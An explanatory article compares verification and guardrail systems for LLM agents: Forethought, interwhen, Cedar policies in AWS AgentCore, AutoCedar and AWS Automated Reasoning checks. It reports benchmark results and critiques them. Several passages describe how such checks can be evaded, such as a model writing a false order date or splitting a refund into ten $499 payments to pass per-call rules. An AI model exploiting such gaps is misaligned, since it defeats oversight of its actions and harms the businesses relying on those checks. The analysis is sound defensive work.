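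*Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives this bookkeeping to a program that works the same way for every request. Each step is either ordinary code or a small language model trained for one narrow job. Each step has an output contract, a set of conditions its result must meet. For example, an extracted name must appear in the source text. If a result breaks its contract, the software retries the step, uses a fallback or stops with an error report. The software limits retries, so every run ends.

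The program has five stages:

1. A small model splits the request into tasks, each of which must match an available function.
2. Code sets up a scratchpad of known values, which stays available in later turns of the conversation.
3. A small model lists which tasks depend on which, and code puts them in order.
4. Code checks whether each task's prerequisites are on the scratchpad. If one is missing, a small model proposes a way to get it.
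5. A small model chooses the function, and code looks for its arguments, first in the user's message and then on the scratchpad. The function runs only if every argument has a value.

### Correcting a passenger's name

One of the paper's examples is a request to change the name on reservation G2LTC4 from Ethan Nguyen to James Nguyen. The airline's update function also needs a date of birth, which the user hasn't given. In simplified form, the program does this:

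```
task 1  get_reservation_details("G2LTC4")
        scratchpad: dob = "1998-08-02"
task 2  prerequisites: reservation loaded, date of birth known
        first_name = "James"       (from the request)
        last_name  = "Nguyen"      (from the request)
        dob        = "1998-08-02"  (from the scratchpad)
        update_reservation_passengers(...)
```

Suppose the first small model had instead proposed a task for `rename_passenger`, a function that doesn't exist. That breaks the contract for stage 1, so the software records the fault and tries again. This time the model proposes only the update. This satisfies the contract, but the prerequisite check in stage 4 fails because the scratchpad has no date of birth. A small model proposes looking up the reservation, code runs the lookup and stores the date, and the check then passes.

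Other mistakes could satisfy every contract. If the reservation covered two people called Nguyen, the program might rename the wrong one. The call would still have a valid name, a real date of birth and no missing arguments.

### What the code guarantees

Bhat and Anaya Gonzalez's team distinguish what code guarantees from what they have only tested. The code ensures that tasks run in an order that follows the listed dependencies, that no call is sent with a missing argument, and that the scratchpad never loses an entry. But small models list the dependencies, split the request and choose the functions, and the contracts catch only some of their mistakes.

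On synthetic test examples, the five small models gave exactly the right output 87.4% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. If a request used each model once and their errors were independent, all five outputs would be right about 73% of the time. Contracts would catch some of these errors, but the team hasn't measured how many wrong outputs pass the contract checks.

The last step has no contract. A separate base model reads the program's record of its work and writes the final response, and it may ignore parts of that record.

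### Forethought's results and costs

The table shows average percentage scores on six tests from four benchmark suites. Three of the tests come from τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company.

| Base model | Alone | With Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.9 | 72.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.2 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.7 | 72.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.2 | 75.9 |
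| Kimi K2.6 | 72.3 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | – |

The median relative gain was 32%. Forethought narrowed the largest gap between the base models' scores from 37 points to 4.4. Scores with Forethought therefore seem to depend mostly on the program, which includes five trained models that the base models didn't have when tested alone. Every score comes from a single run, so Kimi's tiny lead over Opus is weak evidence that it performs better.

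With Kimi, two rival methods did worse than plain prompting. GEPA, which searches for a better prompt, averaged 71.2%, and Recursive Language Models, in which the model writes code to inspect its input, averaged 57.8%.

The checks matter more than the division into steps. On three of the tests, GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.3% alone and 77.7% with Forethought. When the researchers kept the small models but removed the contracts, prerequisite checks and repairs, its score fell to 39.1%. With the same change, Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 82.4% to 66.4%, slightly above the 63.1% it scored alone. Without checks, an early mistake carries through to every later step. The researchers removed all the checks together, so the experiment doesn't show which helped most.

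To build the program, the team worked through 300 scenarios by hand and trained the small models on 16,502 examples. They don't report running costs or delays, and they haven't tested the program on unfamiliar sets of tools.

### How interwhen checks a model that reasons freely

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, doesn't prescribe the steps. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 prompted the model to reason in a custom format. The current version instead prompts a copy of the model to report how far the model has got. It has three functions, which can be illustrated with a puzzle where the model has to make 24 from the numbers 1, 5, 5 and 5, using each once.

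1. **Extract.** At intervals, the software copies the unfinished reasoning and adds the start of a sentence about the best expression so far. The copy completes the sentence, perhaps with 5 × 5 − 1, while the original continues.
2. **Verify.** A short Python program checks the expression. It equals 24 but leaves out a 5.
3. **Intervene.** The software stops the original, returns it to the point where it made the copy, and adds a note about the mistake. The model might then find 5 × (5 − 1/5).

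If the expression is correct, the software can end the reasoning early. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

| Task | Checker | Alone | With interwhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 | Python | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| Mazes | Python | 88.5 | 97.7 |
| Positions on a map | Z3 | 74.7 | 84.7 |
| Large logic-grid puzzles | Z3 | 79.2 | 92.2 |
| Writing Lean code | Lean compiler | 56.1 | 71.6 |

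The number puzzles took 38% fewer tokens than before, but the map questions took 53% more. Checking during the reasoning worked better than checking only the answer. On mazes, with the same checkers and up to four attempts, checking during the reasoning scored 97.9% and checking only the answer scored 88.8%.

### interwhen and tool calls

A tool call such as a refund can't be rolled back the way generated text can, so interwhen checks tool calls before running them. The check can read a call's name and arguments directly because they are already structured. A small model extracts any other values the check needs from the user's message.

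Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the checks for the shop and the phone company in τ²-Bench from their policy documents. One of the shop's checks blocks a refund call unless the money goes back to the original method of payment. But elsewhere the paper gives a fuller rule that also allows refunds to an existing gift card. If the fuller rule applies, this check would wrongly block the refund for order A17.

To catch coding mistakes, the team also had a model write a formal specification of each rule and a Lean proof that the code matches it. A person still has to compare the specification with the policy. The reviewer found no mismatches for the phone company's 20 rules.

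Much of the gain on the phone company's tasks came from finding out what the benchmark required. Checks based on the policy alone raised the Qwen3 model's score only from 32.2% to 42.1%. The score rose to 71.1% after the researchers studied the model's runs on ten training tasks and added rules that the policy had left out or misstated. For example, the policy allowed customers to add at most 2 GB of data, while the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. The score reached 87.7% when a small model also listed the calls that each request needed and the software checked that the agent had made them.

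A simple model shows when such checks help. Let δ be the chance that an agent that has kept to the rules breaks one at the next step, and γ the chance that it recovers after a violation. In the long run, the probability that it is following the rules is

γ / (γ + δ)

Two of the phone company's rules had an estimated δ of 0.45 and γ of 0, so an unchecked agent would eventually break a rule and never recover. If a checker catches and repairs every violation, γ rises to 1 and the long-run probability of compliance rises to 1/1.45, or about 0.69. In the actual runs, which were short, compliance rose from 0.62 to 1.00.

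False alarms can cancel out the benefit of checks, because they may introduce errors into a correct run or block useful actions. On AgentSafetyBench, which gives only vague descriptions of failures to avoid, the full set of checks raised the safety score from 48.8% to 72.3%, but the helpfulness score fell from 98.2% to 89.3% on tasks that an agent could complete safely.

### A Cedar rule for refunds

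Cedar is a language for writing permission rules. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses it in AgentCore, a platform for running agents. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call that passes through it against these rules. The feature has been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes two rules for refunds. In simplified notation:

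```
permit  ProcessRefund  when  refundAmount < 500
forbid  ProcessRefund  when  orderDate + 90 days < now
```

Cedar denies every call that no `permit` rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit`.

| Call | `permit` matches | `forbid` matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $120, order 30 days old | Yes | No | Allow |
| Refund $620, order 30 days old | No | No | Deny |
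| Refund $120, order 120 days old | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| Delete a customer's account | No | No | Deny |

Neither the order of the rules nor anything the model writes in its reasoning can change the decision. Cedar can also hide a tool from the agent if the rules would deny every call to it.

The first row shows only that the refund is permitted. The customer may never have returned the goods, or the agent may have confused two customers. The agent could also make ten refunds of $499, because the rules check each one separately. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes other systems that use the history of calls to check the order of events and where values came from.

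The rules also depend on accurate inputs. A customer's membership tier can come from a signed login token, which the model can't alter. But the amount and order date in the refund rule come from the tool call, which the model writes. If the model gives an old order a recent date, the `forbid` rule doesn't match. A tool that looks up the date itself would prevent this.

### Writing Cedar rules with AutoCedar

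AWS also lets developers describe rules in ordinary language. A model translates them into Cedar, and a solver looks for faults such as a rule that can never apply. But a rule can pass these checks and still give the wrong people access. In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) therefore specify what the policy must allow and deny before a model writes it.

In their main example, a musician shares an album through an app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. A model translates each sentence into a short condition, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves it. Software then combines the conditions into a floor, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling, the most that it may allow. The model writes the full policy, and Cedar's solver checks that

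floor ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The check covers every possible request for the actions that the written requirements allow or restrict, but no requests for other actions.

The model's first policy passed. To demonstrate a failure, the researchers removed the embargo rule by hand, and the solver found a counterexample in which the producer downloads a track under embargo. The software sent back the counterexample with an instruction to tighten the policy. If a policy denies something in the floor, the software sends an instruction to loosen it.

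The solver doesn't check whether the floor and ceiling are right. If the system records only that a user is a "band member", members of any band can download this album, and every later check will still pass. In the actual run, the model avoided the problem by linking each album to its band.

AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the correct one for 178 of 200 written requirements, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish, and the other 19 produced policies that passed all their checks but had wrong floors or ceilings. In 17 of these, the floor forced the policy to allow requests that the correct policy denies.

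Some instructions have no suitable Cedar rule. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates part of a clinical agent's policy into Cedar and leaves out rules that require judging what the agent writes.

### Requests that nobody foresaw

| System | What developers supply | What happens when nothing covers a request |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | The program, its contracts, descriptions of the tools and trained small models | It reports that no function fits, skips that task and continues with the others |
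| interwhen | Checks, and the points at which they apply | The model continues unchecked |
| Cedar | Permission rules and the data they refer to | The gateway denies the call |

AutoCedar reduces the work of writing Cedar rules, but someone still has to approve the conditions. If a text doesn't make clear whether it lists every permitted case, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to decide. Developers can reverse Cedar's default of denying actions. The clinical policy starts with a rule that allows every action and then adds specific prohibitions, so it allows any action that nobody thought to prohibit.

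Suppose a customer asks for a refund 100 days after ordering because the parcel spent two months in the post. Cedar denies the request under the two refund rules, however reasonable it is. Forethought issues the refund if it finds a suitable function and all its arguments, unless a prerequisite sets a time limit. interwhen blocks the refund only if one of its checks covers the age of the order.

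## A commercial service that checks answers against company policies

AWS sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) that checks what a chatbot tells customers about a company's policies, such as its refund rules. Cedar can stop an agent from paying a refund, but it doesn't check such statements. ARc translates the policy into formulas in advance, then translates each answer and uses a solver to test whether the answer follows from the policy. In Amazon's own benchmark, ARc approved few wrong answers, but it also withheld approval from 85% of the correct ones.

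ARc is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that developers can place between a model and its users. ARc became generally available in August 2025. Some of its developers also built VeriCoT, which looks for new premises for every chain of thought. But ARc uses a fixed set of rules, so people can review the rules before any customer asks a question.

### From a policy document to formal rules

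The first stage produces a policy model, which consists of typed variables and the rules that connect them. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, illustrate it with the admission prices of a park. In simplified notation, part of the policy model looks like this:

```
isLowSeason       true/false  does the visit fall in the low season?
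feeAfterDiscount  number      fee after discounts, before tax

rule 1:  isLowSeason → admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee
rule 2:  2 × customerCredits ≤ feeAfterDiscount
```

The system builds the model in three steps:

1. Software splits the document into passages.
2. A language model translates each passage into variables and rules. If the result is malformed, the model receives the error and tries again.
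3. Software merges the results. It combines variables with similar meanings, renames those that share a name but differ in meaning, and removes duplicate rules.

ARc turned a 274-page document into 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. Each rule describes one case at a time, such as one visitor or one booking, because ARc's logic cannot express "for every" or "there exists". An and colleagues argue that policies written for people rarely need either.

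### Vetting the rules

The first version of a policy model may contain translation errors, and the document may be ambiguous, so AWS gives customers several ways to review the rules.

A linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns, reports unused variables, contradictory rules and separate groups of rules that share no variables. Such groups may arise because the translation gave one concept two names. Reviewers can also read each rule in "if … then" English, which is produced by fixed templates so that no language model can introduce new mistakes at this step.

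A person can write a test as a question and an answer, along with the expected verdict. If the actual verdict differs, the fault may lie in the rules or in the translation of the test from prose. The solver can also generate a situation directly from the rules for a reviewer to judge as possible or not. This involves no translation from prose, so if the reviewer decides the situation should not be possible, that points to a fault in the rules.

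Arroyo, a member of AWS's Community Builders programme, prepared an expense policy from which ARc extracted 55 rules. *Amazon Bedrock Automated Reasoning Checks* describes how a generated test then exposed a gap in the policy itself that Arroyo hadn't noticed. The test checked whether an employee could spend $1,001 on something other than travel without advance approval. The rules allowed it, and so did the policy document, which required such approval only for certain kinds of expense.

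Since November 2025, ARc has also been able to write question-and-answer tests from the source document, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). The tests save work, but they could repeat a misreading already in the rules, as in semantic self-verification.

### Translating each answer several times

In the second stage, language models translate a question and its answer into premises, P, and a claim, C. The premises are the facts of the case, and the claim is what the answer concludes from them. For "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", P is that the visitor has at least $50 and C is that the visitor can enter the park.

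By default, ARc produces three translations using different models, and a solver compares them. A translation supports the pair P and C if it entails "if P, then C" without contradicting P. The confidence score is the share of translations that support the pair:

confidence = supporting translations / all translations

If two models translate an answer as "entry allowed" and the third as "entry not allowed", the two readings score 2/3 and 1/3. The default threshold is 3/3, so ARc reports the translation as ambiguous. ARc compares the meanings of the formulas, whereas LINC's majority vote compares only the labels a prover returns.

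The models can agree on a wrong translation. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* warns that a model may record "2 years" of service as the number 2 in a variable that counts months. If all three models made this mistake, the confidence score would be 1.0. To prevent this, customers write a description for each variable that states its unit and the phrases people might use for it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy.

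### Seven verdicts

Suppose a company has two rules about parental leave:

```
full-time and more than 12 months' service → eligible
full-time and 12 months' service or less   → not eligible
```

With M for the policy model, ARc can return seven verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P entail C | A full-time employee of 18 months hears "You qualify" |
| Invalid | M and P entail the opposite of C | A full-time employee of 3 months hears "You qualify" |
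| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither | An employee of 18 months, who may be part-time, hears "You qualify" |
| Impossible | P contradicts M or itself | "I'm full-time and also part-time" |
| Ambiguous translation | Too few translations agree | "Can they take leave?" |
| No translation | The variables can't express the text | A question about cooking pasta |
| Too complex | The text or its formulas exceed a limit | An answer with hundreds of connected claims |

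A long answer may contain several claims with different verdicts, and ARc then reports the worst one.

Only "valid" counts as approval. For "invalid", ARc lists the rules the answer breaks, so a model can rewrite the answer. For "satisfiable", it gives one situation in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. Comparing them usually shows which condition the answer left out.

A verdict can be wrong if a rule is missing or the models record a fact incorrectly. Without the second rule, the answer to the employee with three months of service would be "satisfiable" instead of "invalid", because the first rule doesn't exclude anyone. If the models recorded two years of service as two months, the wrong answer "You don't qualify" would be "valid".

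### A senior with $35.40

The park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but anyone who receives a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy $1 credits for $0.60 each, in blocks of five, and use them to cover up to half of the admission fee. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense".

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers that it isn't. Without credits, the chatbot is right:

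| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount (40% or 25%) | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Paid with credits | – | $15.00 |
| Remaining cash payment | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Price of the credits | – | $9.00 |
| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits but can afford the ticket with them. The chatbot's answer therefore doesn't follow from the policy, and ARc returns "satisfiable" along with both situations. An and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the answer, and both wrongly accepted it. Both models worked out the case without credits correctly, but they dismissed using credits because that would reduce the discount, and didn't calculate the resulting price.

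The verdict also depends on how ARc formalized the word "expense". Its calculation taxes what the visitor actually spends, including the $9 for credits. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125 instead, it would be $3.8125, and the same purchase would go over budget at $35.94. All three translations of the answer agreed in this example, but they used the same policy model, so only vetting, not their agreement, can show whether the tax rule is right.

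### What a soundness of 99.4% means

An and colleagues tested ARc on questions from ConditionalQA, a dataset of policy documents in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and made most of the 186 others by altering correct ones, for example by deleting a condition or reversing a "yes". Nobody had vetted the policy models. The researchers ran each of the 563 items three times, which gives 1,689 decisions. At the strictest setting, with all three translations in agreement, the results were:

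| | Correct answers | Other answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 169 | 10 | 179 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 | 1,510 |
| Total | 1,131 | 558 | 1,689 |

The researchers' main measure, which they call soundness, counts wrong approvals as a share of all decisions:

soundness = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

precision = 169/179 = 94.4%

recall = 169/1,131 = 14.9%

In logic, a sound proof system never proves anything false, but this soundness score doesn't offer that guarantee. A checker would score 100% by approving nothing, since it would make no wrong approvals, and 67% by approving everything, since two thirds of the answers here are correct. If a chatbot were right 99% of the time, approving everything it wrote would score 99%.

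An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favors cautious systems, and they also report recall. They chose it because companies with thousands of conversations a day want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. For a customer who receives an approved answer, precision, the share of approvals that are correct, is more useful. About one approval in 18 was wrong.

The estimate is also less certain than one based on 1,689 separate items would be, because each item appears three times. The ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four items, and seven more wrong approvals would have put soundness below the researchers' target of 99%.

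### How other checkers compare

The table shows the number of approvals and the three measures (in per cent) for some of the systems in the same test. SelfCheckGPT generates several responses and looks for inconsistencies between them.

| Checker | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4 | 94.4 | 14.9 |
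| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2 | 93.2 | 16.9 |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4 | 92.2 | 28.0 |
| LLM judge, all three verdicts agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 32.4 |
| LLM judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1 | 92.7 | 55.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0 | 89.2 | 86.3 |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 6.6 |

Redundant translation removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals that ARc made with a single translation, but also 148 of the 317 right ones. It therefore filtered out bad translations but reduced coverage a lot. LINC approved answers even less often, mostly because it failed to produce usable formulas for 696 of the 1,689 decisions. ARc had five such failures.

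ARc's lead in soundness over the LLM judges comes largely from approving fewer answers. Out of 1,000 answers like these, ARc would approve about 106, of which 6 would be wrong. The judge with extended thinking, a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.5, would approve about 397, of which 29 would be wrong. ARc's precision is 94.4% and the judge's is 92.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Whether ARc is the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong approval would do and on what happens to the answers ARc doesn't approve. An and colleagues argue that withholding approval is not a failure in a regulated business, because a model can revise the answer or a person can take over. With these settings, though, nearly nine in ten answers would need to be revised or handed to a person.

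A further experiment kept ARc's extracted rules but replaced the solver with an LLM judge. When the judge read the rules instead of the document, its precision was 93.5% and its recall 24.7%, close to what ARc achieved with a single translation and a solver. When it read both, its recall rose to 34.2% and its precision fell to 90.6%. The solver therefore has no clear advantage over a careful judge in the scores on this benchmark, but the solver's verdicts come with the rules that support them, which an auditor can check.

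### Vetting an airline's refund policy

To measure the effect of human review, An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy and tested the translation before and after the review. The 62 tests included sentences from the policy, and questions and answers written by people and by a model.

| Policy model | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not vetted | 11 | 2 | 84.6% | 25.0% |
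| Vetted | 20 | 0 | 100% | 45.5% |

Vetting improved both measures, but the test is small. Only 18 of the answers deserved rejection, and although all 18 were rejected, the true error rate could still be as high as about 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while correcting the rules, and only about a third of the tests were new.

One correction concerned an exception in a different part of the document. Near the beginning, the policy denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Later it grants refunds in special cases, such as when the airline denied the passenger boarding. ARc had turned these into two separate rules:

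```
flight operated and passenger didn't travel → no refund
airline denied boarding                     → refund
```

If an airline turns a passenger away from a flight that then takes off, the passenger meets both conditions, and the rules require opposite results. ARc returned "impossible" and listed the two rules, which showed the reviewers where to add the exception.

The policy's text didn't resolve other problems. For example, it offers a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who fly anyway can claim it, so somebody at the airline has to decide. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a separate system for checking compliance with company policies, gives an idea of how much vague wording matters. It reports that accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4% when the model worked with more explicit versions of the rules.

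The review took several person-hours. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes two workflows added in June 2026 to reduce such work. In the first, the customer supplies tests, and the system works out which changes would make the policy pass them. The second rewrites variable descriptions and types that often cause ambiguous translations. Customers must approve each change, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*. Because the first workflow adjusts the policy to pass the supplied tests, customers need new tests to find out whether the policy has improved.

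### Revising answers until they pass

ARc's explanations are meant to help a model correct its answers. An and colleagues tested this on vetted policies from six businesses. ARc approved 9% of the answers at first, and 46% after three rounds in which a model revised the rejected ones.

Within five rounds, 83.3% of the answers first judged "invalid" and 68.8% of those first judged "satisfiable" became "valid", compared with 24.6% of the ambiguous ones and none of the "impossible" ones. A language model can add a missing condition to its answer, but it can't fix a contradiction between two rules or supply a variable that the policy model lacks.

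These figures count answers that ARc accepted, so they don't show how many were correct. The same experiment on the ConditionalQA items gives some outside evidence. ARc's approval rate there rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after up to ten rounds, but an LLM judge rejected roughly 43% of the approved answers (calculated from the published scores). That judge had also rejected two thirds of the correct answers in the main benchmark, so the judge, rather than ARc, may have been wrong.

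A more telling test used 14 questions that, according to human annotators, the documents don't answer. ARc approved a revised answer to one of them. An LLM judge that gave both the feedback and the verdicts approved nine, and three other checkers approved all 14. ARc therefore seems less likely than the alternatives to approve an unsupported answer after revision, though 14 questions are too few to estimate a reliable rate.

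### The advertised 99%

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". Recall, the natural measure of how well a checker detects correct responses, was 14.9% in the benchmark and 45.5% with the vetted airline policy. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4% and 61.3%. Of the measures An and colleagues report for the benchmark, only soundness reaches 99%.

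AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) words the claim differently, and neither announcement describes a test behind the number. The later post on refinement limits the figure to "unambiguous translations", which excludes cases where ARc's models disagree. "Up to" could also refer to the result for the most favourable policy alone. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still advertised up to 99% accuracy without limiting the figure to unambiguous translations.

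Amazon ran the evaluation itself, and all but one of the researchers list AWS as an employer. Outsiders can't repeat the main test because the altered version of ConditionalQA isn't public. The researchers concede that deleting conditions and reversing answers may not reproduce the mistakes chatbots actually make. No independent benchmark of the service seems to exist.

*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025), another paper from AWS, puts ARc's rules for accounting and financial regulation into an agent's prompt as guidance, without using ARc's checker. This raised the agent's factual correctness on financial questions by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. The result suggests that the extracted rules can help a model, but the experiment did not test ARc's verdicts.

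### A user's test and the documented limits

In an example from Arroyo's article, a model told a new full-time employee that the holiday allowance was probably 15 days, and added remarks about how the days build up, a possible waiting period, manager approval and carrying days over to the next year. Checking this answer took 11.4 seconds, within the 5 to 15 seconds that An and colleagues report as the average delay.

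ARc labelled the claim about 15 days "satisfiable", which means only that the rules allow the figure, though Arroyo treats the label as mathematical confirmation. In ARc's example situation, an employee had −1 years of service, so the policy model evidently had no rule against negative numbers.

Another finding in the same response was "valid", but the only claim it covered was the formula "true", which holds under any policy. ARc listed the four added remarks as untranslated, which means it had not checked them. An application that looked only for the word "valid" would have missed this.

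AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns about this with the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy model has a variable for doctor's notes but none for whether they are genuine, the claim may pass the check. ARc also takes the facts in a question as given. It can confirm that a full-time employee of 18 months qualifies for leave, but it can't confirm that the person asking works full-time or has been there that long.

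The same documentation lists several limits. ARc works only in English and needs the complete answer, so an application can't check text while the model is still writing it. A source document can have at most 50,000 characters, and customers have to split longer ones and merge the parts. Checks that involve exponents or irrational numbers may time out. In their paper, An and colleagues add that tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to translate without human help.

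ARc returns its findings without blocking anything, and the developer's application then shows the answer, has a model revise it or asks the customer for more information. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Greenlight, a newer AWS service in preview that blocks agents' tool calls if they violate approved policies.
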